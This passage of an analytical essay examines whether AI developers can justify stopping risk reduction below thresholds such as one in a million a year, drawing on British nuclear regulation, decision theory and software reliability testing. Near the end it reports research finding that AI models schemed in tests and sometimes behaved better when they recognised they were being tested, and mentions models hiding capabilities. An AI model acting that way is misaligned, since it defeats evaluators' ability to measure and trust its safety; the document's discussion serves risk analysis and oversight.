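OpenAI uses the same reasoning to justify its high bar for severe harm, which is meant to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. Safeguards can also do damage. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might stop legitimate work, including cyber defense. The same monitors on a model with weak cyber skills would interrupt useful work and prevent few attacks.

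These are good arguments for limiting outside checks and detailed analysis, but weaker ones for ending the duty to reduce risk. A developer that already knows of a cheap, harmless safeguard can install it without taking up an evaluator's time, and if a monitor would do more harm than good, the cost test already lets the developer leave it out. ONR similarly told inspectors to focus elsewhere but left the operator's duty in force.

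### ALARP between two risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted companies to start with risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a fixed percentage. They acknowledged that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

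Their method works backwards from an acceptable risk. The developer traces the steps from a model's ability to the harm, and finds the ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. If 1,000 criminals may together cause no more than two extra attacks a year, the limit is an increase of

2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 percentage points

in each one's chance of success. That is the figure assumed earlier for High. The calculation also shows what the developer has to watch. If there are 2,000 criminals, the limit falls to 0.1 percentage points, and the capability threshold should fall with it. A company that records the threshold but forgets the calculation will not notice this.

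ALARP would apply between two such thresholds, dividing AI risks into the same three regions as HSE's framework. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year as an example. Using two thresholds would improve on most company frameworks, because companies would have to adopt worthwhile safeguards against a wide range of risks that they could accept without further reduction under a single threshold.

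But under the 1974 Act, the duty to reduce risk continues even below the lower threshold. A company that copied only the two numbers would therefore exempt itself, below that threshold, from a duty that every British nuclear operator still has. A developer could avoid this by using the lower threshold only to decide which models get detailed review.

Koessler and colleagues also cautioned that a risk threshold may encourage a company to produce artificially low estimates. Setting one also requires decisions about how to weigh the benefits of AI, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. They thought regulators could set thresholds most legitimately, since these decisions affect all of society. Under OpenAI's framework, the company makes most of these decisions itself.

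A later review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), finds that emerging AI safety practices are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it. It also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer that has not listed a kind of misuse cannot know whether the risk from it is below a threshold.

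The established approach still has a floor, however. Ziosi and colleagues describe mitigation as reducing risk "until acceptability is reached", which is the stopping rule that the Commission objected to in the medical device standard. If developers adopted conventional risk management without a separate duty to take practicable measures, they would have better evidence about where their models stood but could still stop once the risk was acceptable.

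### Safety cases that cover training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks. Some of the first designs for AI safety cases are based on the claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or in other words, because it is below a capability threshold.

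Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases begin too late. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly use safety cases to judge whether a finished model is safe to release. They then rely on having found no serious problem, instead of explaining which choices in training reduced the danger.

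This difference affects what a developer owes below a threshold. Suppose leaving some dangerous biology papers out of the training data would halve a model's ability to help an expert, with little harm to its other uses. A developer that first examines the finished model may find it below the High threshold and never consider leaving the papers out, whereas one that builds its safety case from the beginning has a reason to compare the data with and without them before training, when the change is cheapest. A developer can use a safety case to identify the measures that a continuous duty would require, although the safety case does not itself create that duty.

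Critics of safety cases worry that developers will treat a finished document as a reason to stop reducing risk. One paper that Feakins and colleagues discuss interprets British military standards to mean that developers can stop testing once they have a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reject this interpretation because the Ministry of Defence expects people to keep reassessing a system until it is withdrawn. They accept, however, that badly made cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company was going to do anyway.

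After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved towards safety cases that cover training. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continued any frontier reinforcement learning run, without making this conditional on a High or Critical rating. The paper described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

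By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its safety standards. These rules largely remove the threshold below which its frontier models need no safety analysis. But reviewers still ask whether the protections are sufficient, so practicable improvements may remain optional once a model is approved.

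OpenAI has also proposed new thresholds for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They would also limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and adjust the limits as confidence in safety methods grows. Under the proposal, common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to less careful ones.

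The main measure, used alongside other tests, would be perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without moving closer to the threshold. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code, and that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

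## What a one-in-a-million line would permit if the harm struck everyone

The lower threshold that Koessler and colleagues give as an example, 1 in a million a year, comes from rules about the risk to a single person. At a reactor, that person is one of a few thousand neighbours, and most accidents would leave the rest of the country unharmed. If an AI system killed everyone at once, each person's risk would equal the chance of the event, so a lower threshold for individual risk would also be a lower threshold for the risk of human extinction.

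The calculations below are illustrations. HSE wrote its guideline for workplaces and the people around them, and £2 million per death is a round British figure that other countries might not use.

### 8,200 deaths a year

Suppose one developer's systems have a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the expected number of deaths is

8,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,200 a year.

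Removing that risk would be worth £16.4 billion a year, even without any weighting towards safety. If the duty to reduce risk stopped at 1 in a million, the developer could refuse any measure up to that price. For example, it would not have to install a monitoring system that cost £100 million a year and halved the risk, even though the system would be worth £8.2 billion a year, or 82 times its cost.

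The number of deaths this headroom permits grows with the number of people exposed. At the plant with 10,000 neighbours, letting the risk rise from 0.2 to 1 in a million added one death every 125 years on average. When everyone is exposed, the same rise adds 6,560 expected deaths a year.

In almost every year, nobody would die. A hazard that killed 8,200 people every year would have the same expected toll, but the survivors could count the victims, find the cause and fix it. A cost test based on expected deaths treats the two hazards alike, so £16.4 billion probably understates what people would pay to avoid extinction. The price per death is also unreliable at this scale, because multiplying £2 million by the number of people alive gives £16.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year.

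One of HSE's reasons for its guideline fails here too. HSE compared the line with each person's background risk of death, but that background consists of people dying separately while others carry on. An extinction risk should be compared with the background risk of extinction. In a philosophy thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) considers several possible lifespans for humanity, including a million years. If the risk stays constant, a species expected to last that long has about a 1 in a million chance of dying out each year. An AI risk at HSE's line would double that annual risk of extinction, whereas it would raise an individual's ordinary risk of death by only one part in ten thousand.

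### Why two floors differ by nine orders of magnitude

The British nuclear line for accidents that kill 100 or more people, 1 in 10 million a year, allows 0.00001 expected deaths a year from an accident that kills exactly 100. Keeping that number constant for 8.2 billion people gives

0.00001 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or about 1 in 800 trillion a year. The guideline for individuals is about 820 million times higher, a gap of nearly nine orders of magnitude.

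The gap arises because HSE's guideline fixes the risk per person, while the scaled nuclear line fixes total expected deaths at 0.00001. As more people are exposed, HSE's guideline therefore permits more expected deaths, while the nuclear line permits less risk per person. The two agree when ten people are exposed, because ten people at a risk of 1 in a million each add up to 0.00001 expected deaths. Beyond that, every tenfold increase in the number of people widens the gap tenfold.

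HSE's criterion for large accidents supports the stricter approach. It limits the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at one site to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE developed it using FN-curves, which plot the frequency of accidents killing N or more people against N, and based it on the risk that ministers judged just tolerable at Canvey Island after improvements. At exactly 50 deaths, the criterion allows 0.01 expected deaths a year. Scaling it up in the same way would make an extinction risk intolerable above about 1 in 820 billion a year.

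So a 1 in a million chance of extinction is broadly acceptable on HSE's scale for individuals, but on the scaled criterion for disasters it is 820,000 times the level at which the activity should stop.

HSE did not intend its criterion to be scaled this far. It says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The scaling also assumes that expected deaths should stay constant. If the frequency had to fall a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, because people especially dread large disasters, the intolerable level would be around 1 in 10²⁰ a year. But the nuclear line has no upper limit on deaths, so read literally it would permit extinction at 1 in 10 million a year, or 820 expected deaths a year.

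HSE admits that it has no settled way to compare disasters. Comparing them may require weighing a child's death against an elderly person's, and deciding how much weight to give a dreaded cause of death or the fear of irreversibly harming future generations. HSE says there are no generally agreed values for these factors. Extinction would involve all of them, so HSE's framework doesn't supply a number for it.

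### Where a number for extinction could come from

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators have set acceptable levels of risk: looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Copying seems to be the most common. It has produced wide agreement on 1 in a million as the acceptable risk to an individual, but no such agreement on large disasters. In a survey they cite, the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million (a British figure for transporting dangerous substances) to 1 in 100 billion (a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels).

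The table applies these limits to extinction. "Scaled" means that expected deaths stay constant.

| Limit | Yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths a year | Yearly value of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's guideline for individuals | 1 in a million | 8,200 | £16.4 billion |
| Nuclear line for 100 or more deaths, as written | 1 in 10 million | 820 | £1.64 billion |
| British line for dangerous transport, scaled | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 | £2,000 |
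| Nuclear line for 100 deaths, scaled | 1 in 800 trillion | 0.00001 | £20 |
| Swiss line, scaled | 1 in 800,000 trillion | 0.00000001 | 2p |

A developer that copied its limit from another industry could therefore choose from a range of about twelve orders of magnitude. The lowest floors would do almost no harm, since they would excuse only measures worth £20 a year or less. They would also add little, because the cost test already lets a developer refuse nearly all of those.

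The other two methods do not settle the matter. Regulators who look at accepted risks often start from activities such as driving. Drivers choose to drive and get the benefit, but someone who never uses AI would still share the risk of extinction.

Maritime regulators have tried the third method. They chose aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit society gets for each death. They then applied that ratio to shipping. Suppose the ratio were £1 billion per death and AI companies earned £100 billion a year. The industry could then cause 100 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 82 million annual risk of human extinction. If its revenue rose tenfold, so would the permitted risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may leave out much of AI's benefit, such as scientific advances, so correcting for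 this would loosen the limit further.

### Ignoring what is very unlikely

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues against the rule that one should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

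One of the cases behind Monton's argument is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is only 1 in 10¹⁵, paying him brings an expected thousand happy days. If the chance is smaller, he can promise more. Monton thinks people who reason this way will needlessly end up poor.

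A developer could raise the same objection to claims of extinction risk, since anyone who wants to restrict AI can assert some tiny chance that it kills everyone. But if only people now alive count, the stakes have an upper limit. Removing a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of extinction is worth about £16 a year, so the cost test already rules out significant spending on risks this small, even without a floor.

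One in a million may not be small enough for this argument anyway. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses the philosopher Peterson, who thinks the threshold is vague. He treats a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion as plainly negligible, but a lifetime risk of 1 in a million as disputed. HSE's figure is yearly, so it comes to 80 in a million over 80 years.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring small probabilities. Evidence is often too coarse to give a definite probability for a very unlikely event, so rounding the probability down to zero is sometimes reasonable. This argument helps against the mugger, whose promise has no evidence behind it. It is less persuasive when the evidence cannot distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 10,000, because the higher figure would mean 820,000 expected deaths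 a year.

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no threshold of this kind belongs in a theory of rational choice. In one example, a committee must choose between two paints for a playground. One contains a chemical that very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition, and the other is identical except that it lacks the chemical. If the committee ignores the tiny risk, it has to rank the paints as equally good, which is plainly wrong.

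An AI developer might face the same choice between two training methods that cost the same, one with no risk of extinction and the other with a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. Under a floor at 1 in a million, the developer could choose either, although the riskier method would cause 4,100 expected deaths a year. Defenders of the floor can reply that tiny risks should still break ties, and Kosonen includes such a rule in one of the versions she examines. But the developer could still choose the riskier method if it were £1 cheaper.

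*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities can make a series of choices that leaves them certain to lose. Suppose a developer plans to add a safeguard if tests find that a model has a dangerous skill. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has the skill, and if it does, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it kills everyone unless the safeguard is in place. Before the tests, the chance of catastrophe without the safeguard is 1 in 10 million, so the developer ignores it and pays a small fee to cancel the plan. If the tests then find the skill, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, which is above the line, so the developer pays again to restore the plan. Whatever the test results, it has lost money compared with leaving the plan alone. A developer that always kept to its original plans would avoid this loss, but it would sometimes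 have to run a risk above the line.

People who reject thresholds also have to accept something unattractive. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three faults: it recommends risking arbitrarily great gains for a tiny chance of something vastly better, it permits giving up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it denies that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. So the objections to a threshold do not show that multiplying probabilities by stakes is right in every case.

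Not all of Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections apply to HSE's framework as written. They distinguish ignoring a risk, which means leaving it out of the decision, from accepting it after considering it, and they set aside the literature on tolerable risk. HSE still requires reasonably practicable measures for risks below its line, so it does not ignore those risks in their sense. Their objections do apply to a floor that ends the duty or excuses a developer from analysis.

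The dispute continues. Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Martin Smith, another defender, would set the threshold by how abnormal an event is instead of how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reject this version too, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*

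### A hundred models a year

The most practical objection to a floor is that small risks add up. Suppose 20 developers each release five models a year, and each model adds a chance of just under 1 in a million that everyone dies that year. Every model is below the line, so nobody has to do anything. If the risks are independent, the total is nearly 1 in 10,000 a year, or 820,000 expected deaths. After a century at this rate, the chance that humanity has died out is about

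1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

Lundgren and Stefánsson present this kind of case as a dilemma. If each decision-maker applies the threshold to its own small part of the problem, together they may permit a harm nobody would call negligible, such as the near-certain death of one person. If they apply it to all the risks combined, they have to know about every other risk, including future ones, which is impossible for people with limited information. The threshold then saves no effort, which was one of the main reasons for having it.

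Kosonen describes a similar case in which several asteroids approach the Earth. Each is very unlikely to hit, but at least one probably will. Each defence system can target only one asteroid, at a small cost. If every operator ignores tiny probabilities, none acts and an asteroid almost certainly hits. AI developers are in much the same position if each can make only its own models safer.

Monton and another defender of thresholds, N. J. J. Smith, reply that a person should judge similar choices together. This explains why drivers should wear seat belts even though the risk on any one trip is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a commentary on this debate, describes seat belts as a way to reduce a driver's overall risk. If the chance of dying on one trip is 1 in 10 million, a driver who makes 50,000 trips has a lifetime risk of 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify wearing a belt. By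 the same reasoning, a developer that releases five models a year should consider a century's releases together. If each of those 500 releases carries a one-in-a-million risk, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000.

This deals with the many years but not with the other 19 developers. Kosonen considers extending the reply to groups, so that each agent asks whether the group as a whole has a real chance of making a difference. Somebody then has to decide who belongs to the group, and whether it includes developers that don't yet exist. What one developer ought to do would also depend on how many distant strangers face the same choice, which Kosonen counts against the theory.

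Regulators, however, already set limits on the combined risk from several sources. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, which the regulator later replaced with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The European railway cap on unexamined risks has a similar purpose. To keep the total AI extinction risk below 1 in a million, a regulator could similarly allow each of the hundred models 1 in 100 million, and halve that if the number of models doubled. But this would need an authority over developers in every country, and a developer could no longer claim that 1 in a million was low enough for its own model.

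The total risk could be much lower than 1 in 10,000 if the models would all fail for the same reason. Kosonen notes that the chance of a mugger's promise coming true hardly rises when more people pay him, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. If every model uses the same training method, and there is a 1 in a million chance that the method produces a model that kills everyone, a hundred models may be little more dangerous than one. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, so a developer can't work out its share without knowing how similar its competitors' models are to its own.

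Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count the risk from rivals' future systems as background risk, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

A single developer can also divide one large risk into small ones. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, through 200 separate and equally likely sequences of events. Each sequence has a 1 in 2 million chance, which is below the line, so a developer that assesses them one at a time can ignore them all. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) makes the general objection that people who ignore unlikely possibilities will act differently depending on how they describe the world. Kosonen thinks it seems arbitrary to treat "an AI-driven catastrophe" as the one correct description. This is a serious problem for a philosopher, but a legislator can specify that the limit covers extinction by any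 route.

Barrington adds that such people are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. In the headroom model, a developer below the line has no reason to care whether its risk is 0.2 or 0.9 in a million.

### People who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent all future lives. Kosonen calculates that there would be about 140,000 trillion future people if humanity stayed on Earth for the billion years or so that the planet may remain habitable, with 11 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years. A 1 in a million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 140 billion lives, 17 million times the expected loss among people now alive. Even the scaled nuclear line of 1 in 800 trillion would permit an expected loss of about 170 future lives a year.

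With stakes this large, Monton's worry becomes serious. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion would be worth 140,000 lives, or £280 billion, even though nobody could tell whether it had worked. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold would avoid this conclusion, but *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) argues that doing so does not defeat the case for giving priority to the far future. Kosonen's thesis uses an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the next century is at least 0.1%, which is not negligible.

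Many people would reject the whole calculation because they think someone who is never born loses nothing. On that view, extinction is bad only for the 8.2 billion people it kills.

Thorstad, another philosopher Kosonen discusses, has an objection that works even if future people count. The more dangerous the world is, the shorter the future that any one safety measure can save. In the simplest model, the chance of extinction is the same r in every century, and each century of human life has the same value v. Cutting this century's risk by a small amount δ is then worth

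δ × v ÷ r.

With Kosonen's population figures, v is about 14 billion lives. If r is 1 in 6, Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, cutting the risk by 1 in a million is worth 84,000 lives. If r is 1 in 10,000, the same cut is worth 140 million. People who think AI is one of many grave dangers should therefore put a lower value on a small reduction in AI risk, unless they expect the other dangers to pass soon, which Thorstad doubts.

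These disagreements greatly affect how low a floor for extinction risk should be, but they matter much less to whether 1 in a million a year is low enough, because a floor at that level would permit 8,200 expected deaths a year among people already alive.

### Delay, and other ways to save lives

The best case for a floor starts from the deaths that safety measures can cause. HSE notes that electricity kills about 1 in a million people a year but saves many more by providing light and heat and running lifts and life-support machines. It adds that many activities with such small risks together make the country richer and help people live longer. If AI had similar benefits, delaying it to remove a very small risk could do more harm than good.

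Suppose a new AI system would lead to treatments that prevent a million deaths a year. Each day of delay would mean about 2,740 more deaths. If the system carries a one-off extinction risk of 1 in a million, removing that risk saves 8,200 expected lives, which justifies a delay of three days. But HSE's nuclear inspectors used a proportion factor of 10 for high risks to the public. If regulators applied the same factor here, the developer might have to wait ten times as long, and about 82,000 people would die during those 30 days who could have been saved. A floor at 1 in a million would prevent that delay by removing the duty to reduce the risk further.

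Regulators could also prevent it by giving equal weight to a life lost through delay and a life lost in a catastrophe. The developer would still have to take any measure that caused less than three days' delay, including those that caused none, whereas a floor would remove even that duty. The same reasoning applied to Fingleton's argument about delaying reactors.

Money and skilled people are also limited. Kosonen's thesis compares two ways to donate $10,000. A charity that provides malaria nets would save about 2.5 lives with it. Spending it on AI safety would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 10 billion, again using figures from Greaves and MacAskill. If that catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, the AI safety donation saves 0.82 expected lives, so the nets save about three times as many. AI safety saves more only if the donor also counts future people and expects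 enough of them. Kosonen puts the break-even point at 25 billion people.

If these rough estimates are right, governments that care only about people now alive should not spend without limit on AI safety while cheaper ways to save lives remain. But that comparison depends on the cost of saving a life, not on whether the risk has fallen below some level. A safeguard that halved a 1 in a million extinction risk for £1 million a year would prevent 4,100 expected deaths at about £244 each, compared with $4,000 for the nets. A floor at 1 in a million would allow the developer to refuse to pay for it.

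## Whether a developer could show that catastrophic AI risk lies below a line

A developer could use a floor of 1 in a million a year only if it could show that its own risk was lower. Engineers faced the same problem when they began to rely on software in aircraft and reactors. They found that a requirement such as the railways' limit of one failure in a billion hours is much easier to write than to verify.

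### Three million clean trials

The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is about

p = 3 ÷ n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per trial, because a system with a higher probability would complete all n without a failure less than one time in twenty. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in a million takes three million trials, all without a failure and all representative of real use.

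The floor is a yearly figure, so if one trial is a year of ordinary use, the developer needs three million years. Dividing the year into shorter trials doesn't help. If a model carries out a billion tasks a year and any of them could start the catastrophe, the chance per task must be below 1 in 10¹⁵. Showing that takes three quadrillion tasks without a catastrophe, or 95 years of testing at a million simulated tasks a second.

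Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before it failed, and even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. But testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. A chatbot that answers millions of people a day receives inputs far too often for this exception to apply.

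Repairing faults as they appear does not close the gap. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can trust it only after a long run without failures. The same applies to a developer that retrains a model after finding dangerous behaviour.

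A good record with earlier products adds little. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no idea how often a method succeeds and then sees it succeed in all n attempts. The observer should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe, this gives 21/22, which leaves a 1 in 22 chance of failure. That is surely too pessimistic, because nobody starts from complete ignorance, but 20 successes are still weak evidence about a one-in-a-million risk. For extinction, a clean record is also the only kind anyone could observe, because nobody would survive to see a failure.

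### Starting from prior evidence

Developers know things about a system beyond its test results, and later statisticians found ways to use that knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below an engineering goal, and the method gives the least favourable result across all probability distributions that fit this belief. This avoids the common mistake of picking a mathematically convenient distribution that ends up determining the result when the tests contain few or no failures.

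Suppose the goal ε is 1 in 10 million, the level p to be shown is 1 in a million, and the assessor's confidence before testing is θ. After n clean trials, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is below p is approximately

θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

The table shows how many clean trials bring it to 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Clean trials needed |
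|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the starting belief. For cars, Zhao and colleagues would base that belief partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by ordinary methods. They would also look at how often similar systems had turned out to be free of faults. They still expect some targets to be too demanding to verify in practice. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach to worst-case predictions of future operation without failure.

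An AI developer could copy the idea with a monitor that shuts the model down, but there are limits to what the developer could claim for it in a safety case. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its quality. Reactors also relied on separate protection. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. In experiments where separate teams wrote the same program, the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the second safeguard misses a tenth of what the first misses, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands.

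Faster computers have helped less than one might expect. In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are reliable. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be shown. That level depends on the system and the evidence available, so it may be possible to show higher reliability for a simple shutdown circuit than for a large AI model.

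### When the argument itself may be wrong

If testing can't reach 1 in a million, a developer might argue for the figure from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why a very low figure from an argument is hard to take at face value. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

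P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A developer with an argument for one in a billion would still be slightly above HSE's line.

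A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. At a flaw rate of 1 in 100, the total rises to 1 in 100,000.

When a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it, whereas correcting an estimate of an ordinary risk could just as well lower it. An extreme example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance of an error somewhere in the physics must be vastly greater than that, so we can infer little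 from the figure about the actual risk.

A better objection is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues' figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. If the chance is instead under about 1 in 10,000, and the flaw rate is 1 in 100, the total risk stays below 1 in a million. But the developer needs a separate reason to believe the chance is that low, because it can't rely on an argument that is assumed to have failed.

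A second, independent argument would lower the total risk in the example to about 2 in a billion, because if each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments about the same AI model may well share an assumption, such as that the model isn't hiding what it can do. If half the flaws in one argument also defeat the other, the total risk is about 0.5 in a million, only a factor of two below the line.

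Ord and colleagues also separate an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory and the calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, which physicists understand extremely well. No comparable theory predicts how a trained AI system will behave in a new situation. Suppose a safety argument has a 90% chance of resting on an adequate theory, a 90% chance of using an adequate model and a 99% chance of having correct calculations. The whole argument then has about an 80% chance of being sound. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance when the argument is unsound, the total risk is about 1 in 5,000, or 200 times the line.

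### Tests, experts and risk models for AI

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. AI models can break this assumption because some of them recognise tests, which aircraft software doesn't do. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers also found that models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did so. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests. Even if it doesn't, a rate of 1% is 10,000 times higher than 1 in a million, although most of the behaviour in such tests would not cause a catastrophe.

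Tests of ability are also reaching their limits. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A developer whose safety argument depends on the model being unable to carry out long projects therefore cannot rely on this measure for the most capable models. A 50% success threshold also gives little information about what a model might do once in a million attempts.

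Expert judgement doesn't clearly place AI risk above or below the line. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate in Kosonen's thesis is at least 0.1% over a century, or at least 10 in a million a year. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over a century at about 1 in 10, or roughly 1,000 in a million a year, though his definition also includes disasters that some people survive. These figures cover all AI, so if 20 developers contributed equally, each would impose a risk of at least 0.5 in a million a year on the lower estimate and about 50 in a million a year on the higher one.

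*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough figures. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, its engineers had no large statistical trials either, and doing nothing would still have been a decision. The essay adds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the worry about Pascal's Mugging hardly applies. These are good reasons to act on imprecise estimates, but they don't help a developer that needs to prove its risk is very low.

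Quantitative risk models replace one overall judgement with a chain of smaller ones, such as how many people would misuse a model and how often they would succeed. Ziosi and colleagues describe two proposals from 2025 that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, but find that developers have made only limited use of such approaches. The proposals explain how to build an estimate but don't provide a tested probability of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues report that nearly all analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems this uncertain.

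Suppose a model estimates the risk by multiplying five quantities, each of which may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result may be wrong by a factor of about 12. An estimate of 1 in 10 million could then be 1 in 850,000, which is above the line. If all five quantities are too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 1 in 41,000. Neither figure accounts for routes to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

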